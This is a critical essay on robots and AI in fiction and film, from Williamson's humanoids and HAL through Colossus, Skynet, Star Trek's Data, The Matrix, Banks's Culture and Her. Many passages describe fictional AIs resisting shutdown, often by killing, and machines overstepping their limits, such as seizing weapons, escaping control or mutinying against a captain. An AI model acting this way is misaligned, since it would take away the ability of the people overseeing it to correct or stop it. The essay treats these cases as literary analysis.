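Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that the Prime Directive makes the same basic demands as Asimov's laws. In both, preventing harm overrides obedience in practice, and the robots must intervene when a person is at risk. Asimov had noticed the difficulty in "Little Lost Robot", which appeared four months before Williamson's story. In it, people get round the problem by building a few robots with a weaker First Law. Williamson extended the duty to intervene to every risk in life and made a redesign impossible.

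He also had the humanoids count unhappiness as a harm they could cure by surgery. Complaints would be the most obvious way to find out whether the humanoids serve people well, but the humanoids soon operate on anyone who complains, and the complaints stop.

The humanoids have a reasonable defence. They have ended war, crime and poverty, and a reader might prefer boredom to what happened on Sledge's home planet, which humans nearly sterilized. But Sledge at first tried only to amend the directive so that people could take risks and make their own choices. He set out to destroy the humanoids after they stopped him. The story is therefore a stronger argument against help that nobody can decline or change than against help in general.

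Williamson's "With Folded Hands" was among the ten longer stories, from a ballot of seventy-six, that won the most votes in a poll of the Science Fiction Writers of America (Bova, 1973, *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame Volume 2A*). Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, uses it as an example of how science fiction authors answer one another's stories. Kirkus Reviews found Williamson's sequel novel, *The Humanoids*, more hopeful.

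McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, sees deep ambivalence about rationality in the novel, but Williamson defends technology in the interview. He says that people have probably lost too much of their old faith in it, and that no realistic utopia could do without it.

### Robots on the screen

The best-known film robots of the 1950s raise the same questions about obedience. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor named Klaatu lands in Washington with Gort, a huge, silent robot who melts the army's weapons after a soldier shoots Klaatu. Klaatu explains that his people built robots like Gort as police, gave them absolute power to punish aggression and cannot take that power back. He says Earth can live in peace or be destroyed. Williamson presented such irrevocable power as a catastrophe, but the film presents it as wise, perhaps because Gort polices only violence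 and otherwise leaves people alone. The film is based on Harry Bates's story "Farewell to the Master" (1940), in which the robot turns out to be the master.

Robby, the robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), cooks, sews and makes bourbon for the ship's cook. His owner, Dr. Morbius, shows that Robby is safe by ordering him to shoot a visitor. Robby freezes and sparks until Morbius cancels the order. Later an invisible monster attacks. It comes from Morbius's unconscious mind, and destroying it would mean killing him, so Robby's safeguard, working as designed, stops him from defending anyone.

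*The Invisible Boy* (1957), released when newspapers were calling computers electronic brains, features a rebel machine. A government supercomputer has spent years getting its designers to improve it, until it is clever enough to plan its escape and world domination. It overrides Robby's safeguards and uses him to take the chief scientist's son hostage, but Robby will not hurt the boy and eventually smashes the computer. In *Gog* (1954), by contrast, the robots that kill people at a research base are following radio signals from an enemy aircraft, much like the remote-controlled robots of 1930s films.

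### Astro Boy and the comparison with Japan

In Japan, the most famous robot of the decade was the child hero of Osamu Tezuka's comic *Mighty Atom*, which began in 1952 and is known in English as *Astro Boy*. A scientist loses his son in a traffic accident and builds a robot copy. When he realizes the copy will never grow up, he rejects it and sells it to a circus. A kinder professor rescues the boy, who goes to school and uses his strength to protect people. Unlike Frankenstein's creature, who turns to murder after a similar rejection, Atom finds someone to take him in.

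People often cite Atom as evidence that Japanese fiction is friendlier to robots than Western fiction. He was a hero to a generation of children, including many who became roboticists, and the later robot cat Doraemon is friendly too. A common explanation is that objects can have spirits in Shinto, so a machine with a mind seems less unnatural.

Tezuka's own work complicates the claim. In his earlier comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial child learns the truth about its origins and leads robots in a revolt. The robots in *Astro Boy* live under laws that forbid them to harm people or go abroad without permission, and many stories are about human prejudice against them. In a 1965 storyline, persecuted robots found their own country and Atom fights on their side. Late in life, Tezuka complained that people saw the series as a promise that technology would bring happiness, when he had also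 meant to show how unchecked progress causes discrimination and hurts living things.

Another popular Japanese robot of the time had no feelings about humans. *Tetsujin 28-go* (1956) is about a giant robot that the Japanese army designed as a weapon. The robot obeys whoever holds its remote control, so the boy who owns the remote has to keep it away from criminals.

The comparison also tends to use works from different periods. Doraemon dates from 1969 and the Terminator from 1984. In the 1950s, Americans had Robby on screen and Asimov's conscientious robots in print. A fair test would compare many stories from both countries in the same years, rather than a few famous characters.

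Friendly robot characters don't necessarily make people like robots, either. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries in the 2000s and found that Americans were the most positive about robots. Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype of a robot-loving Japan suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample doesn't represent whole nations, but the results don't support the stereotype.

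## Computers that take control, 1960 to 1984

In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, the mathematician Marcia Ascher (1962) surveyed computer stories for a trade magazine and found that machines turning on their makers no longer seemed to be a major theme. More of the stories were about human responsibility. In one, confusion follows when someone leaves a minor detail out of a railroad's scheduling program. In another, the computers of an evacuated city keep to their routine so rigidly that they obstruct residents trying to return. Ascher suspected that the public was more afraid of computers than the writers were, and she quoted a newspaper editorial that reassured nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug."

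Over the next twenty years, the best-known computers in fiction ran missiles, spaceships and cities, and people who tried to unplug them often died.

### From the factory to the control room

Čapek's robots could revolt because they had bodies and governments had given them guns. A computer without a body can hurt people only through equipment that people connect to it, so stories about dangerous computers usually depend on someone having given the computer control of something, such as a missile system or a ship's air supply.

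The change came partly from the size of real computers. The machines of the 1940s and 1950s were gigantic, and Franklin (2000) explains in *Computers in Fiction* that writers extrapolated from them to colossal machines that did the computing for a whole society. Few writers foresaw small computers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry mentions a 1959 John Wyndham book in which people still use punched cards in 2044. In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), a single computer runs a city and orders the execution of people who behave illogically.

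Nuclear strategy supplied a reason to put a machine in charge. Missiles leave leaders only minutes to decide, and a threat to retaliate is more convincing if nobody can call it off. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday device on this principle. It works automatically, without a mind or motive of its own, and one American bomber sets it off.

Critics connect the computer stories of these years with the Cold War and with automation. The unsigned essay *Colossus*, about the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, notes that the film opened a few months after the first link on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It blames the film's disaster on the same logic of automation and control that kept the American war machine running in Vietnam. These computers extended the threat of automation from workers, whose jobs had been at risk since the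 1920s, to the people who gave the orders. At the start of *WarGames* (1983), the US Air Force runs a realistic launch drill and discovers that more than a fifth of its missile crews won't turn their keys. Officials treat this reluctance as a defect and replace the crews with a computer.

The Cold War probably explains the weapons in these stories better than it explains the fear of machines. The Conversation (2024) describes a study of more than 50 films about AI, which found that this fear stayed remarkably consistent while its setting moved from the Cold War to the space race, video games and the internet.

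### Why HAL kills

In an early draft of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer is a robot named Socrates. As a demonstration, his designer tells him to cut off the oxygen to two hibernating volunteers, but he refuses, citing Asimov's First Law. In the finished film, HAL 9000 cuts off life support to three hibernating astronauts.

The film offers several clues to HAL's reasons but no explanation. HAL predicts that an antenna part will fail, but the astronauts Bowman and Poole can find nothing wrong with it. They discuss disconnecting him, and he reads their lips. He later tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let Bowman jeopardize it, which could be loyalty or an excuse. Bowman learns from a recorded message, only after disconnecting HAL, that HAL knew a secret about the mission. Kubrick gave another reason in an interview with Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar*,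 saying that HAL had a nervous breakdown because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility."

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL starts making mistakes because he has been ordered to hide the mission's purpose. *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, by the philosopher Dennett (2020), quotes passages showing that he starts killing after he faces disconnection, which he imagines as an unthinkable state of unconsciousness. He decides to protect himself "without rancor but without pity" and to continue the mission alone, as his emergency orders require. Conflicting orders therefore cause his breakdown, but self-preservation is a large part of why he kills.

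In the sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Clarke spelled out that HAL kills the crew so that he no longer has to lie to them. In that book, HAL's creator restarts him and tells him the truth, that he will be destroyed if he helps the new crew escape, and HAL still helps them. People have since applied the novels' explanation to the film as well. Franklin, for example, describes Kubrick's HAL as driven psychotic by a programmed lie.

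Dennett considers how a lawyer might defend HAL. If the stress of the mission disturbed something like his emotions, he could plead diminished responsibility. He could also plead duress, because he believed he was about to die. Dennett would call the disconnection assault rather than murder, because Bowman removes HAL's memory modules without destroying them. But HAL may not have known that anyone could restart him.

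Dennett thinks the weakest point in Clarke's story is the claim that computers of HAL's model never make errors. A program that takes shortcuts through a problem too large to search completely must sometimes be wrong. This criticism fits Kubrick's explanation. If HAL's makers hadn't promoted him as infallible, one bad prediction about an antenna might not have caused a crisis.

### Orders carried out too well

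D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation tell much the same story. Charles Forbin designs a computer to control America's nuclear weapons, and in the film the government seals it beneath the Rocky Mountains so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands to be connected to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles at each other's countries. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet town.

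The machines merge and order the execution of Guardian's designer. After Forbin's team tries to sabotage them, the machines blow up missile sites in both countries. Colossus then offers the world either "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death," in a broadcast speech that TCM's *The Forbin Project* reprints.

Colossus presents all this as doing its job. "I will not permit war. It is wasteful and pointless," it says in a passage that RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes. The magazine Strange Horizons accepts this explanation, reasoning that because people start wars, a computer that must guarantee peace has to control people. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* entry instead says the computer develops its own ambitions. Both readings fit parts of the film. Literal obedience explains why Colossus seizes the weapons and punishes anyone who interferes,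 but not why it also plans to end famine and disease and extend itself into more machines in pursuit of knowledge, which nobody asked it to do.

Much of Colossus's speech repeats Susan Calvin's defence of the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". Calvin says humanity never had a say in its own future, and Colossus similarly calls freedom an illusion. But Asimov's Machines at most make their opponents lose their jobs, while Colossus kills thousands and justifies it by the millions it expects to save. According to the encyclopedia, the film's message is that human idiocy, even if it risks a third world war, is preferable to surrendering to machines. A viewer who thought such a war likely could reasonably prefer to surrender.

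In *WarGames*, the military's computer has spent years playing simulated wars. David, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, connects to it by phone and picks "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer plays to win. It shows the generals a Soviet attack that isn't happening and starts working out the real launch codes. When David asks whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?" A general wants to unplug it, but a shutdown would make the silos launch their missiles, as if the command centre had been destroyed.

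David and the computer's inventor get it to play noughts and crosses against itself. After a long run of draws, it tries every nuclear strategy it knows, finds that none wins, and stops. Like Colossus, it pursues the goal people gave it, but learns the goal is unreachable. The plot was plausible. Franklin notes that malfunctions and human errors at the real command centre had caused dangerous false alarms. In November 1979, for example, a training scenario appeared on the live warning screens as a massive Soviet attack.

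Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction* treats *Colossus* and *WarGames* as long versions of an old joke, in which scientists ask a new supercomputer whether there is a god and it answers, "There is now." The joke comes from Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954). In the story, a man then runs to switch the computer off, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The comparison fits Colossus, but the computer in *WarGames* isn't trying to rule anyone.

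### Hatred, survival and unexplained violence

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Russian and Chinese military computers merge into a single mind called AM. It kills all but five people and tortures the survivors underground for more than a century, telling them at length how much it hates them. Ted, the narrator, thinks AM is angry because people gave it a creative mind but no way to use it, and because it can't go anywhere or belong anywhere. This grievance makes the story partly tragic, although AM's revenge is out of all proportion to it. When Ted helps the other four to die, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot kill itself.

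In *Demon Seed* (1977), a computer called Proteus IV designs a treatment for leukaemia but refuses to help its owners mine the seabed, because mining would kill sea life. It expects them to shut it down and wants a body, so it takes over the automated house of its inventor's estranged wife. Despite its concern for sea life, it imprisons her and forces her to bear a child that will carry its mind.

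*Westworld* (1973) gives its robots no motive, though a viewer may suspect that they resent the guests, who pay to shoot them and sleep with them at a theme park. A fault spreads from robot to robot like an infection, and a robot gunslinger built to lose gunfights starts winning them. The technicians cut the power, but the robots run on batteries, and the technicians suffocate behind electric doors that won't open without power. The chief supervisor admits that other computers designed some of the robots and that nobody knows exactly how they work.

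In *The Terminator* (1984), the Terminator only carries out the orders of Skynet, a computer that never appears. The audience learns Skynet's motive only from a few sentences by Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future who is repeating what he has heard. He says the military trusted the computer to run its defences, and that it became intelligent and saw all people as a threat, not just the enemy. Science Fiction Filmsite gives a different motive, that Skynet decided humans were a waste, but Reese's word "threat" suggests self-preservation. The 1991 sequel is the source of the explanation many people remember, that Skynet attacked because its operators tried to switch it off.

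| Machine | Motive | What happens when people try to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| HAL (film) | Not stated | He kills four astronauts, but Bowman succeeds |
| HAL (novel) | Conflicting orders, then self-preservation | He kills four astronauts, but Bowman succeeds |
| Colossus | Literal obedience, at least at first | It executes the plotters |
| AM | Hatred | Nobody is in a position to try |
| *Westworld* robots | Not stated | They run on batteries, and the technicians die |
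| Proteus IV | Self-preservation and the wish for a body | Its child survives |
| *WarGames* computer | Literal obedience | Nobody dares, because the missiles would launch |
| Skynet | Self-preservation | The 1984 film mentions no attempt |

Only AM, Proteus and Skynet clearly rebel. Judged by motive, the computer in *WarGames* is servile, and so is Colossus for most of the story. People who remember these films as a series of machine revolts have probably forgotten why the computers were dangerous.

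### Partners, property and slaves

Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), has as much power as most of the villains. He runs the Moon's telephones and the catapult that sends grain to Earth, and during the revolution he uses the catapult to bombard Earth with rocks. He became conscious after the authorities kept adding hardware to him. He wants company, especially from people who can tell him which of his jokes are funny. He helps the rebels because they are his friends, which makes this the clearest case of cooperation in the period.

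Other writers were open to rule by computers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976) treats a secret computer takeover as not necessarily bad, and that Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977) suggests machine rule might be benevolent. In written science fiction, humans often revolted against fairly kind computers. In Asimov's "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975), a man disables the computer that looks after the remaining humans. His companions, who had complained of being its slaves, stare at him in silence, and he nervously asks whether this isn't what they wanted.

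The rebel in *Silent Running* (1972) is a man, Freeman Lowell, who tends Earth's last forests in domes attached to a spaceship. When the crew is ordered to destroy the forests, he kills his three crewmates and flees. He reprograms the ship's small, speechless drones to plant trees, operate on his injured leg and play poker with him. Before blowing up the ship, he sends one drone away with the last dome, where it waters the plants alone. The drones obey him, but the film presents them as lovable companions.

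R2-D2 and C-3PO, the droids in *Star Wars* (1977), are also loyal robots treated as property. Scavengers capture them and sell them to Luke Skywalker's uncle, who tells Luke to have R2-D2's memory erased. R2-D2 tricks Luke into removing the bolt that restrains him and leaves to deliver a message from Princess Leia, disobeying one owner to serve another. Later, a bartender refuses to let the droids into his bar. The audience sympathizes with them throughout, but none of the heroes asks whether anyone should own them.

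*Blade Runner* (1982) makes ownership the central problem. Its replicants are artificial people of flesh, like Čapek's robots, and they work as slaves on other planets. Their manufacturer limits their lives to four years as a safeguard. Roy Batty leads a small group that kills people to get to Earth and ask for longer lives, much as Čapek's dying robots beg Alquist for the secret of making more of them. The head of the company tells Roy it can't be done, and Roy kills him. Roy later saves the life of Deckard, the policeman who has been hunting him, and then dies when he reaches the end of his own lifespan.

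*Blade Runner* (1982) portrays its artificial people much more sympathetically than its source, Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Dick's androids lack empathy, and one of them cuts the legs off a spider to see how many it needs to walk.

### Tik-Tok and the Three Laws

John Sladek's novel *Tik-Tok* (1983), which won a British Science Fiction Association award, opens with the words "As I move", a pun on Asimov. In its world, robots have "asimov circuits" that are supposed to make them obey Asimov's Three Laws. Their owners work them until they drop, and some rape them. Tik-Tok, a household robot, murders a child while he is painting a wall and finds that nothing stops him. He decides that the circuits don't exist, and that robots behave well because people have tricked them into believing in something like a religion.

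Tik-Tok goes on killing, becomes a celebrated artist, makes a fortune partly from privatized health care and is elected Vice President of the United States. Sladek is mocking the idea that an engineer could wire a moral principle as complicated as "do no harm" into an intelligent mind. Tik-Tok is plainly a slave, and his mistreatment gives him a good motive for revolt, but he mostly kills because he enjoys it, and Sladek doesn't make him admirable.

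### Warrick's survey

Patricia Warrick tried to study this fiction systematically in *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980). She collected 225 works about computers and robots, mostly short stories, from 1930 to 1977. She recorded thirty-three characteristics of each, including the publication date, the setting, what the computer was for and how the plot developed. She then used a computer to analyse the results.

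Warrick then sorted the fictional worlds into three kinds. "Isolated" systems have one or two characters and a single problem, and many are early stories. "Closed" systems are static societies, mostly dystopias. Author Wars' *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* lists "An Automated Society" and "Who Controls a Totalitarian World?" among the headings in the chapter on closed systems. "Open" systems change as people learn, and humans and machines can live together peacefully in them. Warrick thought the open-system stories were the best and the closed-system ones inferior.

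According to the publisher's summary, reproduced in xirdalium's blog post *cybernetic science fiction*, Warrick condemned the pessimism and poor science in much of the science fiction written after the Second World War. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had similarly attacked science fiction in 1969, especially in English, for its facile treatment of thinking machines. Asimov praised Warrick's book for setting a new high standard, though he was hardly neutral, since it credits him with developing the genre. Asimov and Warrick later edited an anthology together.

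Warrick's pessimism seems to contradict Ascher, who found in 1962 that the gloomy themes were in a minority. Fifteen more years of fiction, including *Colossus* and AM, may explain some of the difference. Their criteria also differed, since Ascher asked whether machines dominate or destroy people, while Warrick's closed systems include societies in which people use computers to oppress one another.

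Her survey can't show how common rebellion was, because it sorts most plots into conflict, puzzle-solving and everything else. The conflict category would include both a story in which a computer attacks its makers and one in which people attack a harmless computer, and it doesn't record what the machine wanted.

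## Rebels, partners and persons, 1985 to 2012

HAL and Proteus IV fight the people who want to switch them off, but Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, hands in his resignation. In "The Measure of a Man", first shown in February 1989, a roboticist named Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more like him. Maddox promises to store Data's memories on a computer and put them back afterwards. Data thinks the copy would keep the facts of his life but lose what it was like to experience them. He also wants to protect the achievement of his maker, who he believes added something unique to the universe. Maddox replies that Data cannot resign because Starfleet, the service he works for, owns him.

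### Property or person

Captain Louvois, the local legal officer, finds an old property statute and agrees with Maddox. Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, demands a full hearing. Louvois is short of staff, so Picard has to defend Data, and Data's friend Riker has to argue that Data is a thing. Riker gets Data to bend a metal bar, removes Data's hand, and then switches him off. "Pinocchio is broken," Riker tells the court, in a speech that TrekCore's *Episode Quotes* reprints.

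Picard doesn't dispute any of this. He says people are also machines, of a different type, and that parents make children without owning them. Then he asks Maddox what makes a being sentient, and Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Data is clearly intelligent, and he can explain what the hearing is about and what he stands to lose, so Maddox has to admit that he seems self-aware. Nobody at the hearing has a way to test whether Data, or anyone else, is conscious.

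A talk with Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, persuades Picard to change his argument. She reminds him that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work. If Maddox succeeds, there will be thousands of Datas, and a wrong ruling about one android will apply to a whole race. Louvois says she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, or whether she does, and rules that Data is free to choose. Shapiro, in *The Measure of a Man*, reads the hearing as a corrected version of the Dred Scott case of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could never be citizens.

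Louvois leaves open whether Data is a person and decides that, when nobody can tell, treating him as property is the worse mistake. The weakness of this argument is that it has no obvious limit. The ship's computer also understands speech and answers questions, but nobody considers whether it has a right to resign. The ruling protects fewer machines than Picard hoped. In "The Offspring" (1990), Data builds a daughter, and an admiral orders him to hand her over to Starfleet.

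The script nearly failed because the series' creator, Gene Roddenberry, objected to Data's refusal. The M0vie Blog (2014) quotes the episode's writer, Melinda Snodgrass, recalling his objection that "Data would be delighted to be dissected!" She answered that they then had no script. Roddenberry's version would have made Data one more obedient robot, but in Snodgrass's script he refuses, wins, and then offers to help Maddox with his research once it is safer, which makes him a partner.

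### The Terminator changes sides

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* was the top-grossing film of 1991, according to The Ringer (2021). Arnold Schwarzenegger plays the same model of machine that hunted Sarah Connor in the 1984 film, but the human resistance has reprogrammed this one and sent it back to protect her son John from a newer Terminator made of liquid metal. The director, James Cameron, had considered making Schwarzenegger fight a second Schwarzenegger, but his co-writer thought that would be boring. Schwarzenegger objected strongly to the script because, he said, "I don't kill anybody."

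In the film, the reversal comes from a change in who gives the orders. John discovers that the machine has to obey him and makes it swear not to kill, so it shoots people in the legs. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Terminator’s’ Generator*, Cameron called a Terminator "blank morally", only as good or bad as whoever programs it. In a longer cut, Skynet stops its Terminators from learning when it sends them out alone, and Sarah and John have to open the machine's head to change the setting.

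Sarah watches the Terminator play with John and decides that it is the best of all his would-be fathers, because it will never leave him, hit him or be too busy for him. The father in Asimov's "Robbie" defends his daughter's robot nursemaid in much the same way. Sarah sets out to shoot an engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, and stops only when she is face to face with him and his family. Cameron says in Syd Field's *James Cameron Terminator 2* that he wanted Sarah and the machine to swap characters, so that she became the Terminator while it became human.

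At the end of Terminator 2, the Terminator says that someone could use the chip in its head to build Skynet. John orders it not to go, but it disobeys and has Sarah lower it into molten steel. Cameron regarded this as the machine's one moral decision. But it may still have been following its programming, since its mission was to protect John and Skynet is the greatest danger to him.

Skynet is still trying to exterminate humanity in the same film, so audiences who came to see the protector also saw the rebellion. Hollywood even made a rebellion film from Asimov's work. The 2004 film *I, Robot* uses his title, and its computer reasons like the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" but sends robots into the streets to put people under curfew.

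### Who started the war in *The Matrix*

The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) grow people in pods, live off their body heat and keep their minds occupied with a simulation of the late twentieth century. The film does not explain how the war between humans and machines began. "We don't know who struck first, us or them," says Morpheus, a rebel captain, in Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*. He does know that humans darkened the sky because the machines ran on solar power. The machines survived by using the pods for power instead.

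Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, gives Morpheus other reasons while interrogating him. He says that evolution has replaced humans as it replaced the dinosaurs, and that humans spread like a virus. These arguments sound like policy, but after sending his colleagues out of the room, he admits that he wants to leave. He hates the simulation and can't stand its smell, and he will no longer have to be there once the last human city is gone.

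"The Second Renaissance", a pair of short films in the collection *The Animatrix* (2003), gives the history behind *The Matrix*. Its director, Mahiro Maeda, said in Matrix Fans' *Interview with Mahiro Maeda* that he had suggested ideas, but that the filmmakers wanted him to stay closer to their story. A household robot called B1-66ER learns that its owner means to scrap it, and kills him. At its trial it explains that it did not want to die. The court has it destroyed, and governments begin destroying the remaining robots. The survivors establish a country in the desert, Zero One, which makes better goods than anyone else and ruins its competitors. The United Nations rejects its request to join. The human nations blockade it and then drop nuclear bombs on it, which do little harm to machines. Later, when humans are losing the war, they black out the sky.

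Humans start the war, but a robot commits the first killing. Whether B1-66ER was the aggressor depends on whether scrapping a robot is an attack on it or a disposal of property. Louvois faced the same question in *Star Trek*, and the court that tried B1-66ER decided it the other way. The machines' later conduct is harder to excuse, because their envoy signs the humans' surrender and then sets off a bomb that destroys New York.

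Summaries can turn a story like this back into the familiar one of machgine rebellion. In its catalogue, ACMI, an Australian museum of screen culture, blames people for inventing the robots but writes that the machines, "desiring autonomy and freedom, rose up against their masters". That sentence describes the first of the two shorts, in which the machines mostly get killed, emigrate, trade and apply for a seat at the UN.

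### The Minds of the Culture

*The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* spend little time on how people and machines would live together if they weren't at war. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks explored that question in ten books, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). His Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people that is spread across the galaxy and has no money or laws. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its starships and its ring-shaped habitats, each of which can hold about fifty billion people.

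In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks explains a Mind's interest in humans by how Minds are designed. Their designers, nearly always other AIs, make them want to live, experience things and understand, and make them enjoy thinking. Such a being needs an interesting universe, and Banks thinks it would find filling the galaxy with copies of itself mad and, worse, boring. He also removes exploitation, the usual grievance, by giving dull jobs such as running a factory to machines too simple to be conscious. Humans and conscious machines each have one vote on anything that affects them. A few AIs still turn out badly, and they can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile.

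The humanoids in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" also give people everything, but they restrict people's freedom, even removing the door knobs. The Culture lets its people take drugs, change sex, live as long as they like or leave for a harsher society. Its worst punishment, for murder, is a drone that follows the murderer for life to prevent another murder.

The usual objection, which characters in the novels also make, is that the humans are pets. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies, religious conquerors he doesn't much like, because at least they are alive and a machine doesn't run them. Banks partly agrees, writing that starships don't need their human crews, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites." In *Excession* (1996), some Minds secretly manoeuvre a cruel species into a war so that the Culture will have to defeat it.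 Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, quotes another critic's remark that the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

The essay *Amputation of Destiny* compares the Minds to Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, without whom the children could have led the armies on their own. An imaginary fan in the essay replies that a better society would have laws against big Minds meddling with small ones. Such laws would deal with the plotting in *Excession*, but not with the deeper complaint that the humans have nothing important to do.

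It is unfair to call the Culture's humans pets, because they can vote and emigrate. But the Minds and lesser machines carry out the results of the votes, and Banks jokes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. The humans could not force a Mind to do anything, so their freedom depends on the Minds' good character. Banks assumes that the designers got that character right thousands of years ago. His is still the fullest account of cooperation in the genre, because he works out what each side gets from it. Heinlein's Mike needed friends and a revolution to join, whereas the Minds have cooperated with humans for nine thousand years.

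### Built to love, built to obey

Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), which he took over from Stanley Kubrick, is about a machine whose makers either got its character wrong or gave it exactly the character they wanted. A company builds David, a robot boy who will permanently love whoever speaks a set of activating words to him. At the start, a colleague asks David's designer, Professor Hobby, what a person would owe a robot that loved them. Hobby replies, without answering the question, that God created Adam to love him.

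Monica, whose own son is in a coma-like sleep, speaks the words. Then her son recovers. After some accidents make David look dangerous, she abandons him in a forest rather than return him to the factory, which would destroy him. He knows the story of Pinocchio, so he sets out to find the Blue Fairy, hoping she will make him a real boy and Monica will love him back. He finds Hobby instead, and rows of boxed Davids ready for sale. Hobby modelled them on his dead son, as the scientist in *Astro Boy* did. David smashes one and lets himself fall into the sea. Two thousand years later, when humans are extinct, their machine successors bring Monica back for one day.

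In Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, David cannot stop loving Monica, even though she does not love him back, and he never wants revenge on her. Lester del Rey had treated the same design as a romance in "Helen O'Loy", where the robot's husband came to love her.

In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), the villain is the obedient machine. WALL-E, a rubbish compactor, has worked alone on an abandoned Earth for seven hundred years and has picked up interests, including musicals. He follows EVE, a probe looking for plants, back to a starship where people have grown too fat to walk and machines bring them everything. EVE has found a plant, so the ship should go home, but its autopilot refuses. Long ago the head of the company that owned the ship decided that nobody could clean up the Earth, and secretly ordered autopilots never to return. The captain shows the autopilot the living plant, but it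 says the order stands. It mutinies out of loyalty to a man now dead, and locks the captain in his quarters. WALL-E and EVE, who by then care more about each other than about their instructions, help the captain switch it off.

In *Moon* (2009), the robot GERTY has almost the same orders that led to HAL's breakdown. It looks after Sam Bell, who runs a mine on the Moon alone, and the company has told it to hide the truth from him. Sam is one of a series of clones, each with an earlier man's memories and a body that fails after three years. When he asks GERTY directly, it tells him. Later it enters a password he needs and suggests that he wipe its memory so the company can't find out where he went. When asked why it helped, GERTY says that helping him is what it does. Like HAL, it has two conflicting duties, but it puts its duty to Sam first. The disposable workers Guinan warned about are human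 clones in this film, and GERTY is the only one on the company's side who treats Sam decently.

### Masters among the Cylons

The television series *Battlestar Galactica*, which ran from 2004 to 2009 after a 2003 miniseries, begins close to where *R.U.R.* ends. Humans built the Cylons as workers and soldiers, the Cylons rebelled, and after forty years of armistice they return with nuclear weapons and kill all but about fifty thousand people. Some Cylons now look human. These come in numbered models with many copies of each, and one that dies wakes in a new body with its memories. One of them says that humanity is their parent and that children come into their own only when their parents die.

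The Cylons act together at first, but living among people changes some of them. One copy of Number Six seduced a scientist to get access to the human defences, and a copy of Number Eight served on the *Galactica* without knowing what she was. Both come to think the massacre was wrong, and they persuade the others to try living with the survivors. The Cylons then occupy the humans' new settlement, and their attempt at peace leads to arrests, suicide bombings and executions.

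The human-looking Cylons finally split over slaves of their own. They have fitted their metal soldiers with a device that prevents independent thought. When their living fighter craft refuse to attack the human fleet, the Number Ones and their allies vote to cut back the brains of the craft to make them obey. The Sixes object. They remove the device from the soldiers and tell them what the Ones have been doing, and the soldiers open fire on the Ones and their allies. In the civil war that follows, the Sixes and Eights ally with the humans.

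John Cavil, the leading Number One, resents his makers for giving him a human body when he would rather see gamma rays and hear X-rays. He wants neither freedom nor a truce. His opponents want children, love or God, so it makes little sense to ask what the Cylons want as a group. Anyone who gave each work a single label would have to file the series under "rebellion", though it spends most of its last two seasons on former rebels who disagree about the rebellion. In the finale, the survivors settle on a new planet and give the metal soldiers a ship, and nobody knows whether the soldiers will come back.

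## Fiction in the years of working AI assistants, 2013 to 2026

In October 2011, Apple put Siri, a talking assistant, on its phones. Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. HAL's conversation was science fiction in 1968, but by the mid-2010s people talked to software every day, mostly to set timers or ask about the weather. Writers could start with a product their audience owned and imagine a better one.

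The machines in *Her* (2013) and *Ex Machina* (2014) need less hardware to be dangerous than earlier film machines did, because their main power is that they can talk to a lonely man. The computers of the Cold War films controlled missiles and air supplies. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), which describes a study of Western films, connects the threat from machines in the 1970s to 1990s with physical strength and resilience.

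### Machines that talk to lonely men

In Spike Jonze's *Her*, Theodore Twombly, who has separated from his wife, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha and speaks to him through an earpiece. She sorts his email, laughs at his jokes and gets his letters published, and they fall in love. Paula Murphy, who wrote a book about AI in film, told Culture Matters that Samantha begins to change as soon as she exists and develops "aspirations and longings".

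Theodore eventually asks Samantha whether she is talking to anyone else. She is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together for somewhere humans can't follow, and Samantha tries to explain this to him kindly. She has no grievance and isn't escaping from anyone. She doesn't need a court hearing to leave, as Data did to resign from Starfleet, and the company that sold her never appears in the film.

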